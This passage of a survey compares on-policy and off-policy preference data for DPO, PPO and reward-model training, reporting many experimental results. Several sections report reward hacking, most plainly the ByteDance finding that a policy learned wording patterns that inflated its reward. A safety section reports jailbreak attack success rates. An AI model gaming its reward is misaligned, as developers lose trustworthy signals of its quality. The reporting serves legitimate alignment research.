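| Qwen's, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma's, after a few tokens from Qwen | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

The first two rows have the same mean reward, so the better result for the rewritten responses suggests that familiarity matters in itself. The responses in the last row have nearly all of Qwen's advantage in reward and nearly all of Gemma's consistency. Their lead may be partly due to tuning, because Wang, Li and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and number of opening tokens for this method but took the settings for Gemma's own responses from earlier work.

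The choice of outside model also matters. Gemma scored only 57.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with added responses from Athene-70B, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-72B.

### An explanation by stages

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains such reversals by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, called preference injection, the model rarely produces good answers and needs varied examples to learn what people prefer. In the second, called preference fine-tuning, the model sometimes produces good answers and gains more from high-quality pairs, which can now come from its own samples.

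They trained each model with DPO for two rounds and tried both on-policy and off-policy responses in each round. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr here is an SFT version of Mistral 7B, and Phi-2 is a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

| Source of the responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
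|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 did best with its own responses throughout. Zephyr first gained more from UltraFeedback, then more from its own responses, and the order made an 11-point difference. Phi-2 never did better with its own responses.

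Testing which stage a model is in requires no training. For each prompt, the test takes two responses from the policy and two from the other source, and a preference model compares each policy response with each of the other two. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the model is in the second stage and should learn from its own responses. (The paper's formula for the score gives the other source's share of wins, but only the policy's share fits its algorithm and results.) Before training, the policy's share was 0.62 for Llama 3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 0.66, and its own responses did become the better source.

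Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across the five models, each tested from three starting points, the score identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. All three Pythia comparisons were decided by less than a point, which makes this record less impressive. The score was wrong only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. A score of 0.58 favoured another such round, but UltraFeedback added 8.5 points and Zephyr's own responses added only 5.5. After a correction for length, Zephyr's responses won just 46% of comparisons, so PairRM may have been rewarding longer answers.

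To separate the origin of the responses from their quality and variety, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's on average but less varied. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses and far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. So variety seems to explain much of UltraFeedback's early advantage, whereas later both quality and familiarity to the model help.

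This account appears to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy sampling most useful when the reference model rarely produced the best responses. But they compared fresh samples with older ones, not with a stronger model's answers. Reward in their main tasks also depended on length, and because samples always differ a little in length, the policy can improve step by step. A weak model's samples may not allow such gradual progress towards a correct proof or a well-organised essay.

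### Repeated rounds

After a round of DPO, responses sampled from the old policy no longer quite match those the new policy would produce. Iterative DPO therefore repeats the cycle of sampling, labelling and training, usually with the policy from the start of each round as the new reference model. Because the reference model changes, β limits only how far the policy moves in each round, and the policy's total distance from the SFT model can keep growing.

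The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a commercial model trained this way. Its developers first ran DPO on a fixed dataset, then added two online rounds in which the latest model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model was used to form the preference pair from them.

Other methods differ in what they regenerate. SPIN (2024) keeps the SFT responses as the chosen ones and regenerates only the rejected ones. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also judges its own responses, and new prompts are added between rounds. In SynPO (2024), the model writes prompts and refines its own answers, with the refined version used as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one.

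A second round of training can add about as much as the first. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 trained on its own responses gained 9.5 points in the first round and 10.5 in the second, although its answers also became 29% longer over the two rounds. Zephyr gained 5.6 points and then 5.5. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with DPO, a second round with new human prompts also added nearly as much as the first. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains level off.

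Each method's design suggests where its improvement should stop. SPIN has no training signal left once the policy's responses are indistinguishable from the SFT examples, so the quality of those examples limits how good the policy can become. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' proof that DPO is close to SFT when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. A model that judges its own responses can improve beyond that limit, but only while it can still tell its better answers from its worse ones.

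Training can sometimes reuse a batch of samples for several updates before replacing it. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did as well with eight updates per batch as with one. A method that imitates the best samples did better with two updates than with one, but too much reuse hurt it. Plain DPO lacks PPO's safeguard against outdated samples, so it may tolerate less reuse.

### Choosing prompts for online training

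Generating and scoring responses to every prompt in every round takes a lot of compute. *OPTune* (2024) uses less by regenerating responses only for the prompts whose current responses have the lowest rewards. This focuses compute on the prompts where the policy does worst, though some of them may be too hard for it.

In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier selection methods that look for a large gap in reward between two responses. These methods save training time but not generation time, because a developer must generate responses to all the prompts before finding the gap. The weight in the DPO gradient also implies that a large gap is of little use if the policy already ranks the two responses correctly.

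Their method, DOTA, estimates the size of the gradient a pair would produce. The exact calculation needs the reference model as well as the policy. In online training the two stay close, so DOTA drops the reference model and uses only the relative likelihood of the two responses under the policy. It also chooses prompts before generation, so the policy answers only a small share of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that this cut computation to about a third for three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without lowering performance across 13 tasks.

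Researchers still disagree about whether elaborate selection is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection in online DPO across several models, datasets, judges and random seeds, and finds that random selection is hard to beat.

### Safety training

The source of the responses can affect safety far more than general benchmarks suggest. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, varying only the preference pairs. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the worst of five harmfulness ratings. The averages below are calculated from the six models' results.

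| Chosen and rejected responses | Average attack success (%) | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy, ranked by a reward model | 14.3 | 1–29 |
| From a pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| From a pool of six similar models, ranked by a reward model | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| GPT-4o's over the policy's | 53.8 | 30–66 |
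| A larger open model's over the policy's | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| Human-preferred responses over the policy's | 56.5 | 31–69 |

When Wang, Chen and colleagues built pairs from UltraFeedback prompts in the same ways, the models' average accuracy on five general benchmarks differed by no more than two percentage points between sources. But these benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests, which are weak evidence of how a model answers open questions.

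They suggest that the policy can take a shortcut when the two responses in a pair come from different models. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the policy's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. The policy had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style without learning what made a response safe. With the policy's own responses, the classifier did worse and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, safety was best when the two responses were moderately easy to separate, since pairs that are too hard to separate may not give the policy a clear signal either.

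Nobody has identified the shortcut. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested three possible shortcuts on pairs with human-preferred responses. Training on these pairs had led to an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equally relevant responses.

Part of the difference may come from the labels. In the last three rows of the table, the source alone determined which response was chosen, so a pair in which both responses refused a harmful request taught only a preference for one style of refusal. The reward-model rows are a fairer comparison, and there the policy's own responses lead by 8 to 14 points. On a cruder measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did as well as or better than the policy's own responses for all six models.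 The evidence against mixed pools is therefore much weaker than the evidence against pairing a stronger model's answers directly with the policy's.

### What to measure before choosing

A team can compare sources on a few hundred of its own prompts before it generates a full dataset. The useful check that takes the least work is Sun and colleagues' win rate between the policy's responses and the other source's. With 500 randomly chosen prompts, its standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points, so a win rate like Zephyr's 40% or Llama 3's 62% would clearly differ from 50%, but 48% would not. The result holds only for the judge and outside source tested, so the judge should be the one that will label the training data. Correcting for length guards against the kind of error that occurred with Zephyr.

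Unlike the win rate, the consistency weight shows how unfamiliar the better responses are to the policy. No one has established a threshold for it. For Gemma, responses with a weight of 0.54 did worse than the model's own despite their higher reward, while those with a weight of 0.90 and almost the same reward did better. If the outside responses win easily but have a low weight, supplying only their opening tokens is worth trying.

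For safety data, training a linear classifier on the finished pairs is also a useful check. Near-perfect separation is a warning sign, especially if the classifier identifies which model wrote a response as easily as it identifies the safer response. An obvious first step is then to rank the responses with a reward model instead of labeling them by which model wrote them.

These measurements go out of date as the policy improves. Zephyr's win rate rose from 40% to 66% in a single round, so a team that trains in rounds should repeat the measurements before each round.

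## What does augmentation do when a reward model is trained first?

In classic RLHF, a developer can add labelled pairs to train the reward model or unlabelled prompts to train the policy. But a more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy, and extra prompts can make the policy worse if the reward model scores the answers to them inaccurately.

### Best and worst samples as reward-model data

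During PPO, the reward model scores the policy's own samples, which can differ from the responses the reward model was trained on. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes how the scores then become unreliable and the policy starts to optimise for the reward model's mistakes.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, tackle this by adding pairs sampled from the SFT model. The name combines "worst" and "best".

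1. A base preference model learns from the labelled pairs that already exist.
2. The SFT model writes *N* responses to each unlabelled prompt.
3. The base model picks the best and the worst, which become the chosen and the rejected response.
4. A new reward model learns from equal parts of the old and new pairs.

The new labels add no human judgement because they come from a model trained on the old ones. They can still help because the responses resemble those the reward model will later score, and because the base model is less likely to misjudge two extremes than two random samples. Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's estimated probability of a preference is never off by more than ε, then for very large *N* the label is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. For example, an error of at most 0.1 would guarantee a probability of at least 80%. The proof assumes that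 the policy can produce a pair with a near-certain winner, and that the error stays small even for the strangest samples, where reward models tend to fail.

In the main experiment, the base model learned from half of the human comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries, and the prompts for the new pairs came from the other half. The policy and the reward models had 11 billion parameters. The win rates below are for the best of 64 samples, as chosen by each reward model, against an ordinary sample from the SFT model. A separate preference model picked the winners.

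| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on held-out human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| The same, plus self-labelled pairs without best-and-worst selection | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| The same, plus best and random samples | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus best and worst samples | 72.5 | 90.4 |

The gains from West-of-N were similar to or greater than those from adding the other half of the human labels. They also carried over to PPO. When GPT-4 compared the trained summarisers, the policy trained with the West-of-N reward model beat the one whose reward model was trained on all the human pairs. Gains were smaller on datasets where the base model was less accurate, which is consistent with its mistakes ending up in the new labels.

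Pace and colleagues then repeated the procedure with samples from the PPO-trained policy. This reduced the gain in accuracy on human pairs but made the reward model better at picking the best of 64 samples. The human pairs contain responses that the policy would rarely write, so a reward model's accuracy on them can be a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

West-of-N was still improving at 64 samples, whereas Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that DPO on best-and-worst pairs got worse between 20 and 60. The models and tasks differ, but a plausible reason is that a reward model has to give terrible text a low score if the policy drifts towards it, while DPO gains little from making such text even rarer.

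### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Reward models can also learn the wrong lesson from correctly labelled pairs. If 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a model can label 80% of the pairs correctly by counting tokens, without reading the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, whose title stands for "robust reward model", counter such shortcuts by pairing a prompt with answers to other prompts. Three rules supply the labels:

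- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one belongs to it, that one wins, even if it was the rejected response in the original pair.
- If neither belongs to it, the result is a tie.

For the prompt about the blue sky, a short answer about scattered light would beat a long, neatly formatted answer about sea salt, and two answers about sea salt would tie. A reward model that simply favours longer answers gets many of the mixed pairs wrong, and training on the ties penalises it for preferring either answer.

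Each original pair yields 14 additional ones without anyone having to write or judge anything. Most are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. About 60% of the chosen responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones, while the lengths in the enlarged set were much more balanced.

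Both reward models were trained from Gemma-2-9b-it. To test the effect on a policy, each reward model was used to rank five answers from the same Gemma model to each UltraFeedback prompt, and DPO was then run on the best and worst answers.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
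| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Policy on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| Policy on AlpacaEval 2, plain | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Mean answer length in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The 19-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes mostly from shorter answers. The plain win rate rose by only 2.2 points, and ODIN, a method that removes only the effect of length from the score, reached 48.3. The ties contributed little, since without them the policy scored 51.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and did slightly better on MT-Bench.

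Accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts such as length matter less in mathematics and code. The borrowed answers also train the reward model to recognize only relevance, and a wrong solution is as relevant to a problem as a correct one.

### Edits to one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method that adds pairs to teach the reward model what it should respond to as well as what it should ignore. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to change one of them while altering the rest as little as possible. The original is preferred to a degraded copy, and an improved copy is preferred to the original. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, a degraded copy might claim that air absorbs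 blue light but keep the same friendly tone and length.

These edits can have side effects. A clearer answer is often longer too, and the reward model might learn to reward the length. CROME therefore takes pairs of answers, both edited and original, and places them under an unrelated question, where they tie. This is the same kind of tie as in RRM. The loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big),$$

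where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the edits. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT. A pairwise model compares two responses and predicts which is better. A Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately, as standard PPO requires.

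| Training data | Pairwise model | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| With RRM's pairs | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| With CROME's pairs | 87.8 | 85.5 |

CROME leads RRM by 5.3 points for the pairwise model but by only 2.0 for the kind of reward model normally used in RLHF. The lead also depends on the quality of the model that makes the edits. When an open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, made them, the lead for the pairwise model shrank to 2.6 points.

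To make a reward model ignore style, Srivastava and colleagues also had a model paraphrase an answer and labelled the two versions a tie. In another version, they rewrote the rejected answer until its content matched the chosen one. Adding any kind of tie improved on the quality edits alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average, while the rewritten rejected answers worked best on reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes such as paraphrases alter the ranking. Paraphrases can change the content by accident, which makes the tie label false.

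The evidence on policies comes from choosing among sampled answers rather than from further training. CROME and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of several Gemma answers, and GPT-4 compared the two picks. CROME won 28% to 14% with 4 samples and 45% to 22% with 32, and the rest were ties. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the growing lead to robustness to rare misleading features, which are more likely to appear in a large sample. However, CROME wins about twice as often as it loses throughout, and the lead grows because there are fewer ties.

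RRM and CROME both produce pairs that look unsuitable for DPO. Near-identical answers can cause likelihood displacement in DPO, but this cannot happen in the same form in a reward model, which assigns no probability to text. Answers to the wrong question would mainly teach a DPO policy to avoid something it rarely does. The standard DPO loss also cannot use ties.

### Better reward models, similar policies

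Researchers usually improve a reward model to get a better policy, and Ivison and colleagues tested how much of the reward model's gain carries over to the policy. They trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone or on a broader mix that added HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and PRM800k. They then trained Tülu 2 13B with PPO against each reward model, always on UltraFeedback prompts. The best-of-16 column covers only the benchmarks that require longer answers, so its values are not comparable with those in the last column.

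| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The mix improved the smaller reward model by almost 19 points on RewardBench and by 1.4 points in choosing among samples, but the policy trained with that reward model was 0.6 points worse. The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback produced the best policy, mainly because of higher scores on GSM8K. The mix improved the policy only on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate with the 70B reward model rose from 26.7 to 31.6.

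RewardBench pairs often contain responses quite unlike the policy's, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A reward model can learn to rank StackExchange posts or human-written dialogue without getting any better at distinguishing between two answers from Tülu 2. Choosing the best of 16 samples is a closer test, because the policy generates all the answers, but it also showed larger gains than PPO training produced.

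*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in experiments with GLM models. Larger reward models improved the PPO-trained policy, but by much less than they improved the selection of the best sample. More training data also made the reward models better at selection, and varying the prompts helped more than varying the responses to the same prompts. Similarly, in the Tülu 3 experiments with DPO, adding unique prompts helped more than adding pairs from existing prompts.

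### Why unlabelled prompts should help

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse the second place where data can enter. They call anything the policy trains on outside the labelled pairs "out-of-preference" data, and compare three methods:

- DPO, which uses only the prompts and responses in the preference data.
- Reward-model optimisation on the original prompts, where the policy generates new responses.
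- Reward-model optimisation on a larger set of prompts, most of which have no labelled pairs.

They treat the task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy can fall short of the best possible reward for three reasons. The learned reward may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_r$. The sample of prompts may misrepresent the prompts that users will send, which causes an error of $\varepsilon_s$. The responses in the dataset may also misrepresent those the policy would give, which causes an error of $\varepsilon_a$. Without a KL penalty, the shortfall is at most

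$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$$

when the policy learns from stored responses, and at most

$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$$

when it generates its own. In the second case the policy can produce as many responses as computing time allows, so the third error disappears. Adding prompts then reduces $\varepsilon_s$. Neither step requires new labels, and neither reduces $\varepsilon_r$.

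These are upper limits, so a method with a lower limit may not do better in practice. The first formula applies to a method related to DPO that maximises a learned reward over the stored responses. It does not strictly cover DPO itself, because removing the KL penalty means setting β to 0, which makes the DPO loss constant.

Li and colleagues therefore also ran small simulations. In the linear bandit, the situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are four actions and 20 preference pairs. In the neural bandit, the situation has 50 dimensions, and there are ten actions and 50 preference pairs. The table shows the shortfall from the best possible reward, so lower is better. The policy and the reward model use the same features in the first column and different features in the second.

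| Method | Linear, same features | Linear, different features | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.487 | 0.435 |
| Reward model, original prompts | 0.069 | 0.283 | 0.323 |
| Reward model, ten times as many prompts | 0.065 | 0.269 | 0.186 |

In the linear problems, most of the improvement over DPO came from training the policy on actions it sampled itself. Extra prompts mattered more in the neural problem, where doubling their number reduced the shortfall from 0.323 to 0.197. Increasing them to ten times the original number reduced it by only another 0.011.

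The third method performs best because the reward model can score actions in situations that the labelled pairs never covered, and the policy can train on those scores. DPO's policy was close to the best policy near the situations in its data but further from it elsewhere. DPO had this disadvantage even with the same features.

Three conditions favour this result. The extra prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they are always relevant. The reward model generalises well enough to be useful on them. There are at most ten actions, so the program can calculate the policy's expected reward exactly, whereas a language model has so many possible responses that its expected reward has to be estimated from samples. All the methods used the same β of 0.01, which may not have been the best setting for DPO.

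### Extra prompts in practice

These conditions held only in part when Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: UltraFeedback, mathematics questions collected from various datasets, or the training set of GSM8K. With GSM8K prompts and a 70B reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% before PPO to 62%. But these prompts closely match the benchmark, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement in mathematics generally.

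With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of mathematics prompts led to lower GSM8K accuracy than UltraFeedback prompts. In Li and colleagues' terms, the new prompts reduced $\varepsilon_s$ for mathematics, but the reward model's error on them was too large. Even the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback struggled to make use of the collected questions.

They then tried to improve the policy across the board by adding 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback and drawing a random 60,908 from the pool. This kept the number of prompts the same as in UltraFeedback. The overall average fell slightly with all four reward models:

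| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mix | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mix | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Using the full pool of prompts did not help either. UltraFeedback already contains varied prompts, including some on mathematics and code, so Ivison and colleagues suggest that the new mixture mainly reduced practice on other tasks.

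The same recipe did far more damage to a policy based on Llama 3 8B. With the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, the policy averaged 65.8 when trained on UltraFeedback prompts and 58.9 on mixed prompts. Reasoning dropped from 60.8 to 40.6 and coding from 55.0 to 48.2, although the new prompts should have strengthened both skills. A drop that large looks more like a training failure than a lack of practice on other tasks. Reusing the settings from the Llama 2 experiments may have contributed, and the policy may have found answers that the reward model scored too highly.

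### How far the data scale

A much larger experiment at ByteDance had the same problem. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an existing set of one million and trained with PPO. The extra prompts did not improve the policy, and its test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

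The cause appeared to be reward hacking, as the policy had learned patterns of wording that inflated its reward. The reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several SFT samples for other tasks. A score above 0.5 meant that the reward model judged the policy's answer to be better than the reference. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read them, many were worse than the reference. Reward hacking was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

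Shen and colleagues responded by adding only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores to the original million. They reasoned that these prompts were harder and less open to reward hacking. They also began training with coding and mathematics, where programs or known solutions can check the answers. In one of their evaluations, the two changes together raised the overall score by 1.1 points over PPO on the original data. Selecting prompts therefore helped where adding all of them had not, although the gain is modest for a search through millions of prompts.

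Hou and colleagues also found that policies improved quickly at the start of training, but further prompts then added little even as the reward continued to rise. They varied the number of responses the policy generated per prompt during PPO from 1 to 16. Most of the benefit came between one and four. More than four responses brought smaller gains on mathematics and coding, and with 16 the score on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, fell markedly. The runs with more responses also used proportionally larger batches, so each update took more computing time.

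The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. With four responses per prompt and a learned 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and GRPO raised it to 52.0. The reward model was trained on correct and incorrect solutions as well as preferences, which probably gave it an advantage on reasoning tasks over one trained on preferences alone. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

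Even perfect preference labels might not remove the ceiling, because comparisons record which response is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses voting theory to show that unlimited, error-free comparisons of fresh responses can still lead to a policy far from the best one. Suppose a model can either answer at once or check its work first, and cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. On 60 questions out of 100, the quick answer is worth 10 points and the checked answer 9, because it is longer. On the other 40, the quick answer is wrong and worth 0, while the checked answer is still worth 9. Quick answers win 60% of the comparisons but average only 6 points, against 9 for checked ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons would favour quick answers, and more comparisons of the same kind would only strengthen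 that preference. Zhao and colleagues argue that this particularly affects reasoning habits such as backtracking, which make a model reliable across many questions without always producing the preferred answer.

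## Does the same data help DPO and PPO equally?

The same data helps DPO and PPO mostly equally, but PPO tends to benefit slightly more. In 2024 experiments that gave both algorithms the same labelled pairs, the datasets that worked best for DPO also worked best for PPO. PPO's advantage was larger when the pairs looked unlike the policy's own responses, because only PPO keeps generating new responses during training.

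### Five datasets under both algorithms

Ivison and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, training Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on each of five datasets, after cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. Both methods used the same preference labels, but PPO also trained the model on responses it generated during training. The starting model's average score was 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | DPO on the uncut dataset |
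|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | – |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with 6.3 points between the best and the worst under either algorithm. The five datasets ranked in the same order under both. A developer could therefore compare candidate datasets with DPO, which takes less compute, and expect a similar ranking under PPO, at least for datasets that differ as much as these.

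Extra pairs could also make up for DPO being the weaker algorithm. On the three datasets that had been cut, DPO with all the pairs scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than PPO with the subset, using 2.6 to 8 times as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues did not run PPO on the uncut datasets, so we can't tell from their results which algorithm gains more from additional pairs.

The averages by skill hide large differences between datasets. This table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

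| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

Only the coding gain appears on all five datasets. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where training on the votes reduced safety about half as much with PPO as with DPO. Nectar accounts for most of the reasoning gain and most of the truthfulness loss, though on UltraFeedback the PPO model was more truthful than the DPO model. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a math problem, which Ivison and colleagues suggest may explain the reasoning gains.

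In a repeat of the comparison, a policy based on Llama 3 8B averaged 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO with a reward model of the same size. The paper's text describes DPO as the better method here, but its results table shows PPO ahead.

### Pairs unlike the policy's own responses

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the starting model and the preference data did not match. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, whose response pairs are labeled separately for helpfulness and safety. The chosen response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Helpfulness in the table is a reward model's score relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

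| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the policy's own responses | 99.9 | −2.96 |
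| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| PPO after the further SFT | 99.6 | 4.47 |

Plain DPO made the model only slightly safer and much less helpful. Further SFT, which moved the policy closer to the data, raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe, which teach the policy to prefer one harmful answer to another, added 9 more points. Dropping pairs in which both were safe raised safety again but greatly reduced helpfulness, as one would expect, because only those pairs were labeled for helpfulness.

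PPO needed none of these fixes. When Xu and colleagues instead had the policy write new responses and a reward model label them, DPO became as safe as PPO but remained far less helpful than PPO trained from the same starting model. The gap was smaller on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. Training DPO on self-generated responses narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

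The largest differences in the paper are in competitive programming. The share of introductory problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts rose from 38.6% to 44.4% with PPO and fell to 34.2% with iterative DPO. On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, plain DPO solved no problems and produced meaningless code. However, the methods learned from different data. PPO received a reward from test cases for every program it wrote, whereas plain DPO learned from stored correct and incorrect programs. Iterative DPO used the tests to label its own programs, but it had only five samples per problem and often had to use a correct solution from the dataset.

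These results also depend on careful tuning of PPO. A basic version solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the SFT model. Normalising the training signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised this to 44.4%. DPO would have beaten the basic version in the same comparison.

Reinforcement learning does not always perform best either. In the 2026 SpecAlign experiments, GRPO and RLOO did worse than a mixture of SFT and DPO. That mixture also trained the model to imitate the chosen responses, so it was not a test of DPO alone.

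### More languages and more pairs

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested translation as a way to add data for DPO and RLOO. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. The model Command R+ answered each prompt in the prompt's language, while Command answered in English and a program translated its answer. A reward model from Cohere ranked the two answers, and the translated one lost 91% of the time. Training on these pairs therefore also steered the policy away from the awkward phrasing typical of machine translation.

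The policy was Aya 23 8B, which covers all 23 languages and had no previous preference training. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on 200 prompts per language. Because it could declare a tie, the table gives both the win rate and the win rate minus the loss rate, averaged over the languages.

| Training data | DPO, wins | DPO, wins minus losses | RLOO, wins | RLOO, wins minus losses |
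|---|---|---|---|---|
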